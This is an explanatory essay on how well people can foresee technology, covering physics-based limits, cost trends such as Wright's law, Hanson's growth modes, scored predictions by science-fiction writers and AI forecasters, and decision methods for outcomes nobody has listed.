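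These experiments refute the claim that precise chemistry always needs water, but they do not show that an assembler is possible. The researchers worked at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero, so the jiggling that worried Jones was almost absent. A few successful reactions are also compatible with Smalley's short list. Before the experiments, Open Philanthropy had found little consensus on whether manufacturing with atomic precision was feasible. Exploratory engineering is more convincing for a rocket, whose main difficulty can be described by one equation, than for a factory that depends on many untried reactions.

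### How an energy limit failed

Limits based on physics can also be wrong. A chemist in 1890 who treated the energy of chemical reactions as the most that anyone could get out of a kilogram of matter would have made the same mistake as the scientist in Arthur C. Clarke's story about two lumps of uranium. The error was enormous:

| Source | Joules per kilogram | Compared with coal |
|---|---|---|
| Burning coal | 3 × 10⁷ | 1 |
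| Complete fission of uranium | 8 × 10¹³ | 2.7 million times |
| Converting all the mass into energy | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 3 billion times |

The last row is today's limit, and it rests on better reasoning than the chemist's. The chemist had surveyed the known sources of energy and assumed there were no others. Today's limit comes from Albert Einstein's theory of relativity, which implies that anything that gives off energy E loses a mass of E/c², where c is the speed of light. A kilogram of coal loses about a third of a millionth of a gram when it burns, and a kilogram of uranium loses almost a gram when it all splits. Since nothing can lose more mass than it has, a kilogram can give off at most 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. This limit does not depend on what happens inside the kilogram, so it would apply to an undiscovered process too.

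In 1890 nobody had a law for calculating how much energy matter contains. The principle that energy cannot come from nothing did not limit how much a lump of metal could hold. A chemist could correctly have said that no known process would release more energy than a chemical reaction, but this is a much weaker claim than that no process ever could.

Today's limit could still fail, because it assumes that relativity is correct and that no object can have negative mass. Energy conservation also does not hold in its usual form for the expanding universe as a whole, though this makes no practical difference to a machine on Earth. And a device could deliver more energy than its own mass contains if it drew the rest from outside, as a solar panel does. A new energy source was enough to overturn the chemist's limit, but overturning today's would require physicists to be wrong about a law they have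 tested in many kinds of reaction.

### Scientists who said it could not be done

Clarke collected examples of experts who had wrongly called something impossible. In the chapter that Fabius Maximus reprints, he divides their mistakes into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the necessary facts are available but the expert refuses to accept what they imply. For example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that flying machines were impossible, even though, according to Clarke, researchers had already published all the basic facts of aeronautics.

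In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for an essential fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's examples are Auguste Comte's claim about the stars and Ernest Rutherford's mockery of atomic power. Rutherford knew that atomic nuclei contain a great deal of energy, but he failed to consider that somebody might find a reaction that released more energy than it took to start. He died in 1937, and the first nuclear chain reaction took place in Chicago five years later.

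Clarke turned this pattern into his First Law, which says that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. Smalley had made a similar remark about scientists who call things impossible, and Drexler quoted it against him in their exchange.

The examples are poor evidence for the law because Clarke chose them for being wrong. To find out how often scientists are wrong when they call something impossible, we would also have to count the times they were right. In 1775, for example, the French Academy of Sciences decided to stop examining designs for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built one since.

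No physical law supported the claims of Clarke's three experts. Birds were already flying when Newcomb wrote, so no law could have forbidden heavier-than-air machines from flying. Comte assumed that nobody would find a way to study the stars' composition from a distance, and Rutherford assumed that nobody would find the right reaction. All three concluded that because nobody knew of a method, nobody would ever find one. The Academy's decision, by contrast, has lasted because conservation of energy rules out every design for a machine that does work forever without an energy source.

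Present-day scientists also mix these two kinds of claim. Do the Math's *Futuristic Physicists?* reports a survey of physicists at leading American universities. Among the professors, 92 percent thought people would probably never travel back in time, and 96 percent thought the same about using wormholes, hypothetical tunnels through space, to cross vast distances. But 64 percent thought jetpacks would probably never be practical for daily transport, though no law of physics forbids them. Students were generally more optimistic than professors. Clarke might have attributed this to the professors' age, but they also know more about what relativity implies.

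### The chance that the argument is flawed

Even a limit that follows from a well-tested law depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account. Let X be the event that an argument says is very unlikely, and let A mean that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

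A calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. Suppose physicists conclude that the chance of anyone ever building a certain machine is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 0.1 percent chance that their argument is flawed, and that the machine would have a 1 percent chance if it were:

- If the argument is sound: 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 ≈ 10⁻⁹
- If the argument is flawed: 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵

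The total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the physicists' figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. This holds even if the physicists call the machine completely impossible, since that only makes the first term zero.

A 0.1 percent chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which is far too young, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model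 omitted a reaction involving one form of lithium.

The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), because "the argument is flawed" covers every possible mistake. Finding a flaw in relativity would not necessarily make time travel possible, since the corrected theory might forbid it too. If the machine had a one-in-a-million chance given a flawed argument, instead of 1 percent, the total would be about two in a billion. The formula therefore shows that nobody should take "one in a billion" at face value, but it doesn't show how much higher the true figure is.

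The same reasoning applies to claims that something is possible. If a design for a molecular factory depends on 30 independent assumptions, each 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. Landauer's limit depends on far fewer assumptions. Designers can improve the factory's odds by adding safety margins, which make each assumption more likely to hold, and by having alternatives for doubtful parts.

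Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the risk. If two arguments each have a 0.1 percent chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The machine's probability then falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million. Two arguments that rely on the same law are not independent, though, because an error in the law would invalidate both.

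Physicists responded with several arguments when critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No single argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small. But Ord and colleagues describe how the safety study added a second argument to the theory that such black holes would evaporate. Cosmic rays strike dense stars with enormous energy, so if such collisions could create dangerous stable black holes, those black holes would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

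We might also learn about the limits of technology from astronomy. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. If travel faster than light were possible, civilisations could reach us from much further away, which would make their absence harder to explain. Their absence is therefore some evidence against such travel, and this evidence doesn't depend on relativity being correct.

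That we have seen no alien visitors is weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, because there may be no other civilisations near enough, or none at all. Suppose the chance of seeing no visitors is 50 percent if such travel is possible and 80 percent if it is not. By Bayes's theorem, someone who gave such travel a 1 percent probability should lower it only to about 0.6 percent after seeing no visitors.

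## Trend forecasts and the record of long-range prediction

Forecasters often estimate when something will happen by extending a trend in something they can measure, such as the price of a product or the output of the world economy, because physical limits don't show the timing. Such a forecast doesn't have to mention the technology, because it predicts only a number and a date.

### Prices that fall as production grows

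In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that aeroplanes became cheaper to build by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law says that the cost of one unit falls as a power of cumulative output:

C = a × N^(−b)

Here C is the cost of a unit, N is the number made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how quickly the cost falls. If b is 0.32, each doubling of N multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or about 0.80, a cut of 20 percent. A device that cost $1,000 after a thousand units would cost about $800 after two thousand and $640 after four thousand. After ten doublings, at about a million units, it would cost about $110, though the formula does not specify how the makers would achieve this.

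Moore's law is the best-known alternative to Wright's law. Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and researchers now use a general version in which a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The two laws agree when cumulative output grows at a steady percentage rate. For example, if cumulative output doubles every two years and b is 0.32, Wright's law implies that cost falls by about 10 percent a year.

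Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart by their forecasts. An earlier comparison quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019) ranked Wright's law first, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. The difference between the laws matters to a government that wants cheaper solar power, because under Wright's law it could make prices fall faster by buying more panels.

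Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well such trends hold. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, plastics and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then forecast each technology's costs from past dates, assuming that the average yearly change over the previous five years would continue. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

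The errors grew with the forecasting horizon for two reasons. Every year brings some unpredictable change in cost, and these changes accumulate. Five years of data also give only a rough estimate of the trend, and a mistake in the trend does more damage the further a forecaster extends it. For a forecast h years ahead that uses m past yearly changes, the average squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows roughly in proportion to:

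h + h²/m

With five past changes, this equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of this figure, so it is five times as large after ten years as after one, and about nine times as large after twenty. With a longer record of 16 past changes, the figure for twenty years falls from 100 to 45.

Farmer and Lafond could attach probabilities to a forecast because they knew how fast errors had grown in the past. Adjusted for inflation, the price per watt of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. They expected it to keep falling by about 10 percent a year, and gave a 5 percent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

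The test made trends look more reliable than they would be in real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond used the whole cost record to choose the 13 technologies they dropped, which include crude oil and nuclear electricity. Someone making a forecast in 1970 could not have known that nuclear electricity would become more expensive. The results therefore show how reliably costs keep falling in technologies that do improve, but not how to recognise those technologies in advance.

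A trend forecast also needs past data, and a product that nobody has invented has no past prices. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by measuring the function instead of the device. For example, they can follow the price of light from candles through gas lamps to electric bulbs, even after people stop using candles. This requires a unit that stays the same. Farmer and Lafond note that electricity has one, the kilowatt-hour, while television sets have improved so much that their prices are hard to compare across decades.

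### Hanson's growth modes

World economic output is the broadest total a forecaster can use. In a paper first written in 1998, Robin Hanson fitted a model to 54 estimates of it, going back to two million BC. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the estimates come from population figures, on the assumption that consumption per person changed little until recently.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats history as a series of growth modes, in each of which the economy doubles at a regular interval. A new mode begins as a tiny part of the old economy but grows much faster. If farming doubles every 900 years, and a new sector one hundredth of its size doubles every 15 years, the new sector will be the larger one after about a century. These are the figures in Hanson's preferred version of the model:

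| Mode | Doubling time | Compared with the previous mode | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | Not applicable | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times as fast | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times as fast | More than 9.2 so far |

In this version of the model, the change from farming to industry is still under way, and growth is approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, a pace the world economy has never reached. The observed doubling time was about 15 years, the figure Hanson used in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later article for engineers in IEEE Spectrum.

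Hanson then asked what would happen if the economy changed modes again and the new mode were faster by a similar factor. The 1998 paper gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The later article gives a doubling time of a week to a month and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times. The later article's two ranges do not quite match, since dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. But even a doubling every three months would multiply output 16-fold in a year.

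The timing is less certain still. If industry lasts for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson also considered the growth of animal brains over the past 550 million years as an earlier mode. It lasted for 16 doublings, and if industry lasts for as many, the next mode would arrive in about 2072.

To check the method, Hanson refitted the models using only data up to 1900. A simpler version with four modes would have predicted that world output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, while the preferred version would have predicted 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold. But the Industrial Revolution had begun long before 1900, so this tests whether the models can follow a change that has already started, which is much easier than predicting a new mode that nobody has yet seen.

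### Objections to the growth modes

Human economies have changed growth mode only twice, so Hanson's inference rests on two speed-ups, too few to tell how much the next one might differ or whether there will be one. The growth of brains adds another example only if it is the same kind of process as economic growth.

The early data are also very poor. Before 10,000 BC, the series contains only two population estimates: about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The doubling time for foraging is essentially an average. Going from ten thousand people to four million takes about 8.6 doublings, and two million years divided by 8.6 is about 230,000 years. A population that stayed level for most of that time and grew in a few bursts would have the same average, so the average is weak evidence of a steady growth mode.

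Later estimates are shaky too. Historians' population figures often depend on their own assumptions about how populations grow, and an error of a factor of 1.5 in the figure for AD 1 would be enough to account for the apparent speed-up in growth between then and 1500. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, who had built a mathematical model of this history, doubts that sophisticated mathematics adds much when the data are so bad, and points out that any curve will fit the past if the modeller doesn't specify how far the data may deviate from it.

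Other curves also fit the history of economic growth. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, found that the economy has on average doubled faster the bigger it has become, which suggests that growth accelerates continuously instead of moving through separate modes, and that there is no next mode to expect. But simple curves of this type reach infinity on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The one Hanson fitted to world output reached infinity in 2004.

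Even with a perfect forecast of world output, nobody could tell what people will be producing. Hanson notes in IEEE Spectrum that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 and that no single technology had much visible effect on the figures, although the computer, the jet airliner and the contraceptive pill all spread during those years. Knowing the 2003 total in advance would not have let anyone infer that any of these would exist.

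Hanson suggests what could start a new growth mode. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that replaced human labour would affect the whole economy, whereas a better way to make goods would affect only a small part. Hanson's best guess was a computer copy of a human brain. This argument is about what is scarce in today's economy and doesn't depend on estimates of what foragers produced.

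### Scoring three science-fiction writers

To learn how well people predict particular technologies, someone has to collect old predictions and check them, since trends don't measure this. Critics had told Holden Karnofsky that forecasts about AI deserved little attention because past thinkers were so bad at predicting the future. He therefore asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a small research firm, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

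These three writers are known as the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. Karnofsky chose them because their fame came from entertaining stories and did not depend on having been right. In about eight weeks, Leech and Yagudin gathered 475 files, covering roughly a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and searched them for predictions. They and their contractors then marked each prediction as correct, as incorrect, or as ambiguous or a near miss, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no date, so the researchers usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

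Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The last column is a stricter calculation from the same numbers, in which a prediction counts as a success only if it was clearly correct:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out ambiguous | Correct, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
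| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Some of the successes are striking. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their telephones to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in the same year that communications satellites might let people do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London, but in 1949 he had wrongly expected robot explorers to be all over Mars by about 1983.

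Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". Asimov looks impressive to him, Clarke solid, and Heinlein bad. Heinlein got one of his most difficult predictions right and 16 wrong, and some of his easier successes were predictions such as the absence of time travel. Karnofsky argues that modern forecasters put far more work into their predictions than the three writers did, and that even a record like Asimov's would be good enough to justify taking AI forecasts seriously.

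The argument depends on the difficulty ratings, because a success rate means little unless we know how surprising the predictions were. A person who lists 20 events that each have a 5 percent chance, and gets four right, has done much better than someone who lists 20 near-certainties and gets 18 right. But the scorers rated difficulty decades later, when telephones with screens were already familiar, and this made it hard to judge how strange such an idea seemed in 1964.

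Karnofsky's hardest test included only difficult predictions about technology that had a definite date. Asimov got five of six right, or 83 percent, excluding four judged ambiguous. Counting those four as failures lowers his score to 50 percent, and ten predictions are too few to distinguish skill from luck.

### How strictly to score

Reviewers have scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions very differently. An admirer's tally of 147 predictions put his accuracy at 86 percent, with 115 counted as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. A harsher reviewer checked the list that the admirer had cited and found that 7 percent were right. The same reviewer also scored others on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Several others had written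 too vaguely to score.

This reviewer counted near misses as misses, and objected that Leech and Yagudin had credited some of the science-fiction writers' statements that could hardly have been wrong, such as the predictions that computers' ability to encourage creativity "may well" be used to the full and that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent. Strict scoring also has a drawback, because it gives no credit to a forecaster who described a device accurately but expected it five years too soon. That forecaster was mostly right if the question is whether people can describe future technology at all.

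The reviewer found much better records among people with deep technical knowledge, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who understood early that the web browser could become more important than the operating system. But the reviewer chose these people from memory, and people are more likely to remember forecasters who were right.

The measured accuracy of a set of forecasts also depends on how the ratings are combined. Volunteers checked 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, rating each on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky reports that 52 percent were flatly false, based on the share of all individual ratings. If the ratings for each prediction are instead averaged and rounded to the nearest category, only about 30 percent are false. The share that are true also falls, from 12 percent to 3 percent, because disagreement among the raters pulls the averages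 towards the middle.

Military forecasts seem to have done far better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored the predictions within their expertise from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). They made 637 assessments, and the average score was 0.76.

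Several of Kott and Perconti's choices helped produce this high number. They left out statements too vague to assess, which is reasonable but removes many of the weakest predictions. They also turned cautious statements into definite ones, so "X may be available if research goes well" became "X will be available". They counted a prediction as entirely true if any advanced country had built and tested a working system, put one on sale or used one experimentally, even if no army had adopted it.

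The researchers' other measures gave even higher scores. They judged 66 of the 81 predictions (81 percent) to be at least half true, and 72 (89 percent) to describe a direction in which engineers had made real progress and were still working. Under the last measure, a prediction could count as correct even if nobody had yet built the weapon it described.

By contrast, a study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti cite, found that only 14 percent of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were successful. Different scoring rules explain at least part of the gap. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. If someone predicted a robot scout vehicle 20 years ahead, it had to appear between year 14 and year 26. If it appeared in year 8, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a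 failure, while Kott and Perconti would count it as a complete success.

The score of 0.76 is also an average for the whole collection rather than a score for any one forecaster. The collection includes a prediction that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft, and another that no such guns would be available on ground or air platforms. At most one of these could come true, and the average would not have helped a reader in 1999 decide which to believe.

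Predictions about sensing, communication and other uses of information averaged 0.87, while those about vehicles, weapons and armour averaged 0.65. This difference is harder to attribute to the scoring, because the same people applied the same rules to all 81 predictions. Richard Albright had found a similar pattern in his review of *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. About 80 percent of its predictions about computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Albright suggested this was because computers were already clearly becoming cheaper and more powerful in 1967. If so, many of the successful predictions about particular devices were really applications of trend forecasts.

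### Recent forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI form a newer record, with better-defined questions. Forecasters now often give probabilities and predict scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), which makes their forecasts easier to judge afterwards.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers the questions settled by mid-2025, reports that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

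According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters had given the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent, according to Longterm Wiki.

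Those averages are weaker evidence of error than they seem. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 10 percent to each of ten independent events, about one of them should happen, and the forecaster's average for the events that happened will be 10 percent. The forecasters missed in the same direction on all three benchmarks, which is better evidence of a mistake. But better language models raised all three scores, so the forecasters may have made one mistake about language models rather than three separate ones.

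Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecast with the best results of the year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The forecasters were predicting much less far ahead than those in the 2022 tournament, and had already seen how fast the models were improving.

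The forecasters did worse on the technology's effects than on the technology itself. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they were about right on benchmarks but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much AI would matter to the public. This fits the older finding that Americans' predictions of technology's effects came true less often than their predictions of the technology. But a single year is a small sample, and the errors went in opposite directions.

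*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a project that is building a larger record by collecting monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and other fields, who can also revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how, in 2026, members updated the forecasts they had made a year earlier about AI's effect on society by 2040. Such updates will show whether the experts changed their minds before events forced them to.

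LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. Asking this didn't require knowing how such a solution would work, because mathematicians had written down the problems long before. Similarly, a forecaster can predict a benchmark score without knowing what method will achieve it, but only if somebody has already thought of the benchmark.

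### Inventions that nobody predicted

All these scores measure how many predictions on a list came true. An invention that nobody predicted is not on the list, so it cannot lower the score. Kott and Perconti consider this a much deeper limitation of their study than the vagueness of the forecasts, and add that for an army, failing to foresee a weapon is just as serious as expecting one that never arrives.

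Suppose forecasters predict ten major inventions over the next 30 years, and eight of them appear, along with 92 others that nobody predicted. The forecasters' accuracy is 80 percent, but they foresaw only 8 percent of the major inventions. They could have had the same accuracy if they had foreseen nearly all of them. The scored records therefore provide almost no evidence of how much future technology people can describe in advance.

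To find out how many major inventions were forecast, researchers could start with a list of them and search earlier writings for forecasts of each one. Arthur C. Clarke's table of unexpected inventions was an informal attempt at this, based on his own judgement. A better study would take its list from a source not written to assess forecasts, such as a general history of technology, and fix the list before the search began.

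The researchers would then choose a cutoff, say 50 years before each invention first worked, and count only what people had written by then. The cutoff matters because forecasts become more numerous and detailed as an invention approaches. For television, they would find a good description of its function from half a century before it existed, but no outline of its electronic mechanism until less than 20 years before.

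Function, mechanism, uses and consequences would need separate scores. With a single score, a writer who wished to see distant events would either be credited with foreseeing television or get no credit at all. If earlier writings described most functions but few mechanisms, that would support the weaker reading of the hunter-gatherer comparison and count against the stronger one.

Hindsight would be the main danger. Anyone who knows about cars will see one in Roger Bacon's chariots that move without animals. To guard against this, the researchers could give old passages to readers who don't know which invention each is supposed to predict, and ask them to choose from a list that includes made-up devices. If readers matched a passage to these as often as to the real invention, the passage would be too vague to count as a forecast.

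A study of past forecasts would have to record the failures as well as the successes. Someone who searched enough old books could find an early mention of almost any invention, along with many devices that never appeared. A correct forecast that was one of a thousand guesses would have been of little use at the time. Reporting both the share of inventions that someone had predicted and the share of predictions that came true would show how common the failures were.

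The search would never be complete, because much of what people wrote is lost or in languages the researchers cannot read. The study could therefore miss some forecasts, and would tend to overestimate how many inventions came as a surprise. A list of 100 inventions would also give only a rough estimate. If the researchers found no earlier description of the function for 30 of them, the range allowing for sampling error alone would be about 21 to 39 percent.

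## Deciding when the possibilities cannot be listed

People have to make decisions that depend on technologies nobody can yet describe. A government that builds a power station to last sixty years, for example, is relying on a guess about what other sources of energy will exist by then. The standard method is to compare the expected values of the options. An option's expected value is the worth of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes.

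Steele and Stefánsson introduce this kind of reasoning with a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or go on uprooting it by hand. Suppose she thinks the moth is as likely to eat the cactus as not. She counts eradication as 10, a wasted release as −2 and carrying on as before as 0:

expected value of releasing the moth = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4

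She should therefore release it. But she has not considered that the moth might eat native plants instead. If she gives this a probability of 0.1 and a worth of −40, and divides the other 0.9 equally between the old possibilities, the answer changes:

0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−40) = −0.4

Australians did release such a moth in the 1920s, and it destroyed the cactus as they had hoped. The cane toads they released in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar fields became pests themselves.

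Before the conservationist thinks of the native plants, she has no probability or value for that outcome. A catch-all such as "something else" lets her assign a probability to outcomes she hasn't thought of, but she still has to decide how good or bad they would be. Even a named outcome can be too vague to value. "The moth upsets the ecosystem" could mean the loss of one shrub or of a forest.

### Outcomes that people cannot value in advance

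Sometimes a person can name an outcome and be almost sure it will happen, yet still not know what it is worth. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), gives the example of someone with a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love it, but they may love it only because the change altered what they care about. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes their values. Such an experience changes one person, whereas a transformative technology changes how a whole society lives.

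Paul concludes that people cannot make such choices in the usual way, by imagining what each outcome would be like for them. She suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become. Critics reply that people can learn a lot from others, for instance from surveys of how satisfied parents are. That helps with parenthood, but the first person to receive a brain implant that adds a new sense would have no earlier recipients to learn from.

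Steele and Stefánsson are more optimistic. They argue that people who expect surprises can plan for them without departing far from standard decision theory. One of their examples is solar radiation management, a technique that could reduce climate change. Even its proponents admit that scientists cannot currently predict all the effects of using it worldwide. A government could therefore allow for unforeseen effects when deciding whether to use it, and judge how bad they might be from what happened after earlier interventions in nature.

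This answers only part of Paul's problem, because Steele and Stefánsson take a person's basic values as given. A government that wants stable harvests will presumably still want them after it learns of a new side effect. But someone deciding whether to become a vampire has to choose whether to judge by their present values or the ones they would have afterward, and no estimate of unforeseen effects can settle that.

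### Keeping options open

Another way to allow for unforeseen outcomes is to choose a plan that people can change later. Suppose a town council that has never thought of electric lighting can sign a forty-year contract for gas street lamps, or pay more for a contract it renews each year. In every case the council has listed, such as a rise in the number of streets, the long contract is worth 10 and the yearly one 8. In an unlisted case, the long contract loses 50 because the town must keep paying for lamps it no longer wants, while the yearly contract is worth 0. If q is the probability of an unlisted case:

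- Long contract: 10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q
- Yearly contract: 8(1 − q) = 8 − 8q

The two are equal when q is 2/52, or about 3.8 percent. Above that, the yearly contract is better. The council can reach this conclusion without describing electric lighting, and could use the record of past surprises to judge whether q is above or below that threshold.

But the loss of 50 is a guess about a case that nobody on the council has imagined. The threshold depends heavily on it:

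| Loss under the long contract in an unlisted case | The yearly contract is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28.6% |
| 10 | 16.7% |
| 50 | 3.8% |
| 200 | 1.0% |

Unlisted cases could also favour the long contract. If something unforeseen made coal scarce, a fixed price would save the town a lot of money. Suppose half the unlisted cases bring a gain of 50 and half a loss of 50. They then average 0 under either contract, so the long contract is better unless an unlisted case is certain.

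Iceland's commitment to hydropower turned out better than anyone could have known at the time. Steele and Stefánsson describe how the country built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a reasonable alternative. Climate change played no part in the decision, but it is now one of the best reasons to have chosen hydropower.

Choosing flexibility is therefore justified only if there is reason to expect surprises to hurt the commitment more than they help it. There often is, because a long contract is written for the conditions its authors had in mind, and most changes to those conditions make it fit less well. The yearly contract could also be worth more than 0 in an unlisted case, because the council could buy the new lamps. But flexibility is worth little if people notice the change too late to act on it.

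### Plans that work across many scenarios

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for planners who cannot agree on probabilities. They set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), and it is now usually called robust decision making. Analysts build a computer model of how each plan would turn out, run it under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for the combinations in which a promising plan fails. They then revise the plan, often by adding a warning sign that would trigger a change of course, and test it again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well in as many scenarios as possible, even if it is not the best in any of them.

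One common measure is regret, the difference between what a plan achieves in a scenario and what the best available plan would have achieved. In every listed scenario of the street-lamp example, the long contract has no regret and the yearly contract has a regret of 2. The long contract would still be better in ten thousand scenarios that varied only the price of coal and the number of streets. Adding one scenario with electric lamps gives the long contract a regret of 50, and a council that wanted to minimise its largest possible regret would switch to the yearly one.

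The method therefore doesn't require analysts to choose probabilities, but its results still depend on which scenarios they include. If they judge a plan by the share of scenarios in which it succeeds, their choice of scenarios acts like a choice of probabilities. A thousand scenarios with cheap coal, for example, will count for more than ten with expensive coal.

Analysts who cannot list every possibility can partly make up for this by describing scenarios in terms of their effect on the plan. The scenario "demand for gas lamps falls by half" covers electric lighting, a shrinking town and inventions that nobody has thought of. But this works only if the analysts' model includes the quantity that changes. A model that compared the prices of coal and hydropower in 1904 would not have included the temperature of the atmosphere.

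Some people look for robust plans without a model. Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, recommends actions that seem to do good across a wide range of scenarios, such as encouraging cooperation, better institutions and philosophical reflection. Tomasik does not recommend faster technology or economic growth, being unsure whether they do good overall.

Tomasik uses an imaginary conversation about seat belts to show how hard it is to judge even a simple action. Seat belts save lives, but the survivors eat meat, which means more suffering for chickens and fish. Safer cars lead to more parking lots, which leave less land for wild animals that would have had short and painful lives. More driving worsens climate change, which could make politics less stable. Each new consideration reverses the verdict, and there is no clear point at which to stop adding more.

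### Whether the long-run effects of actions can guide us

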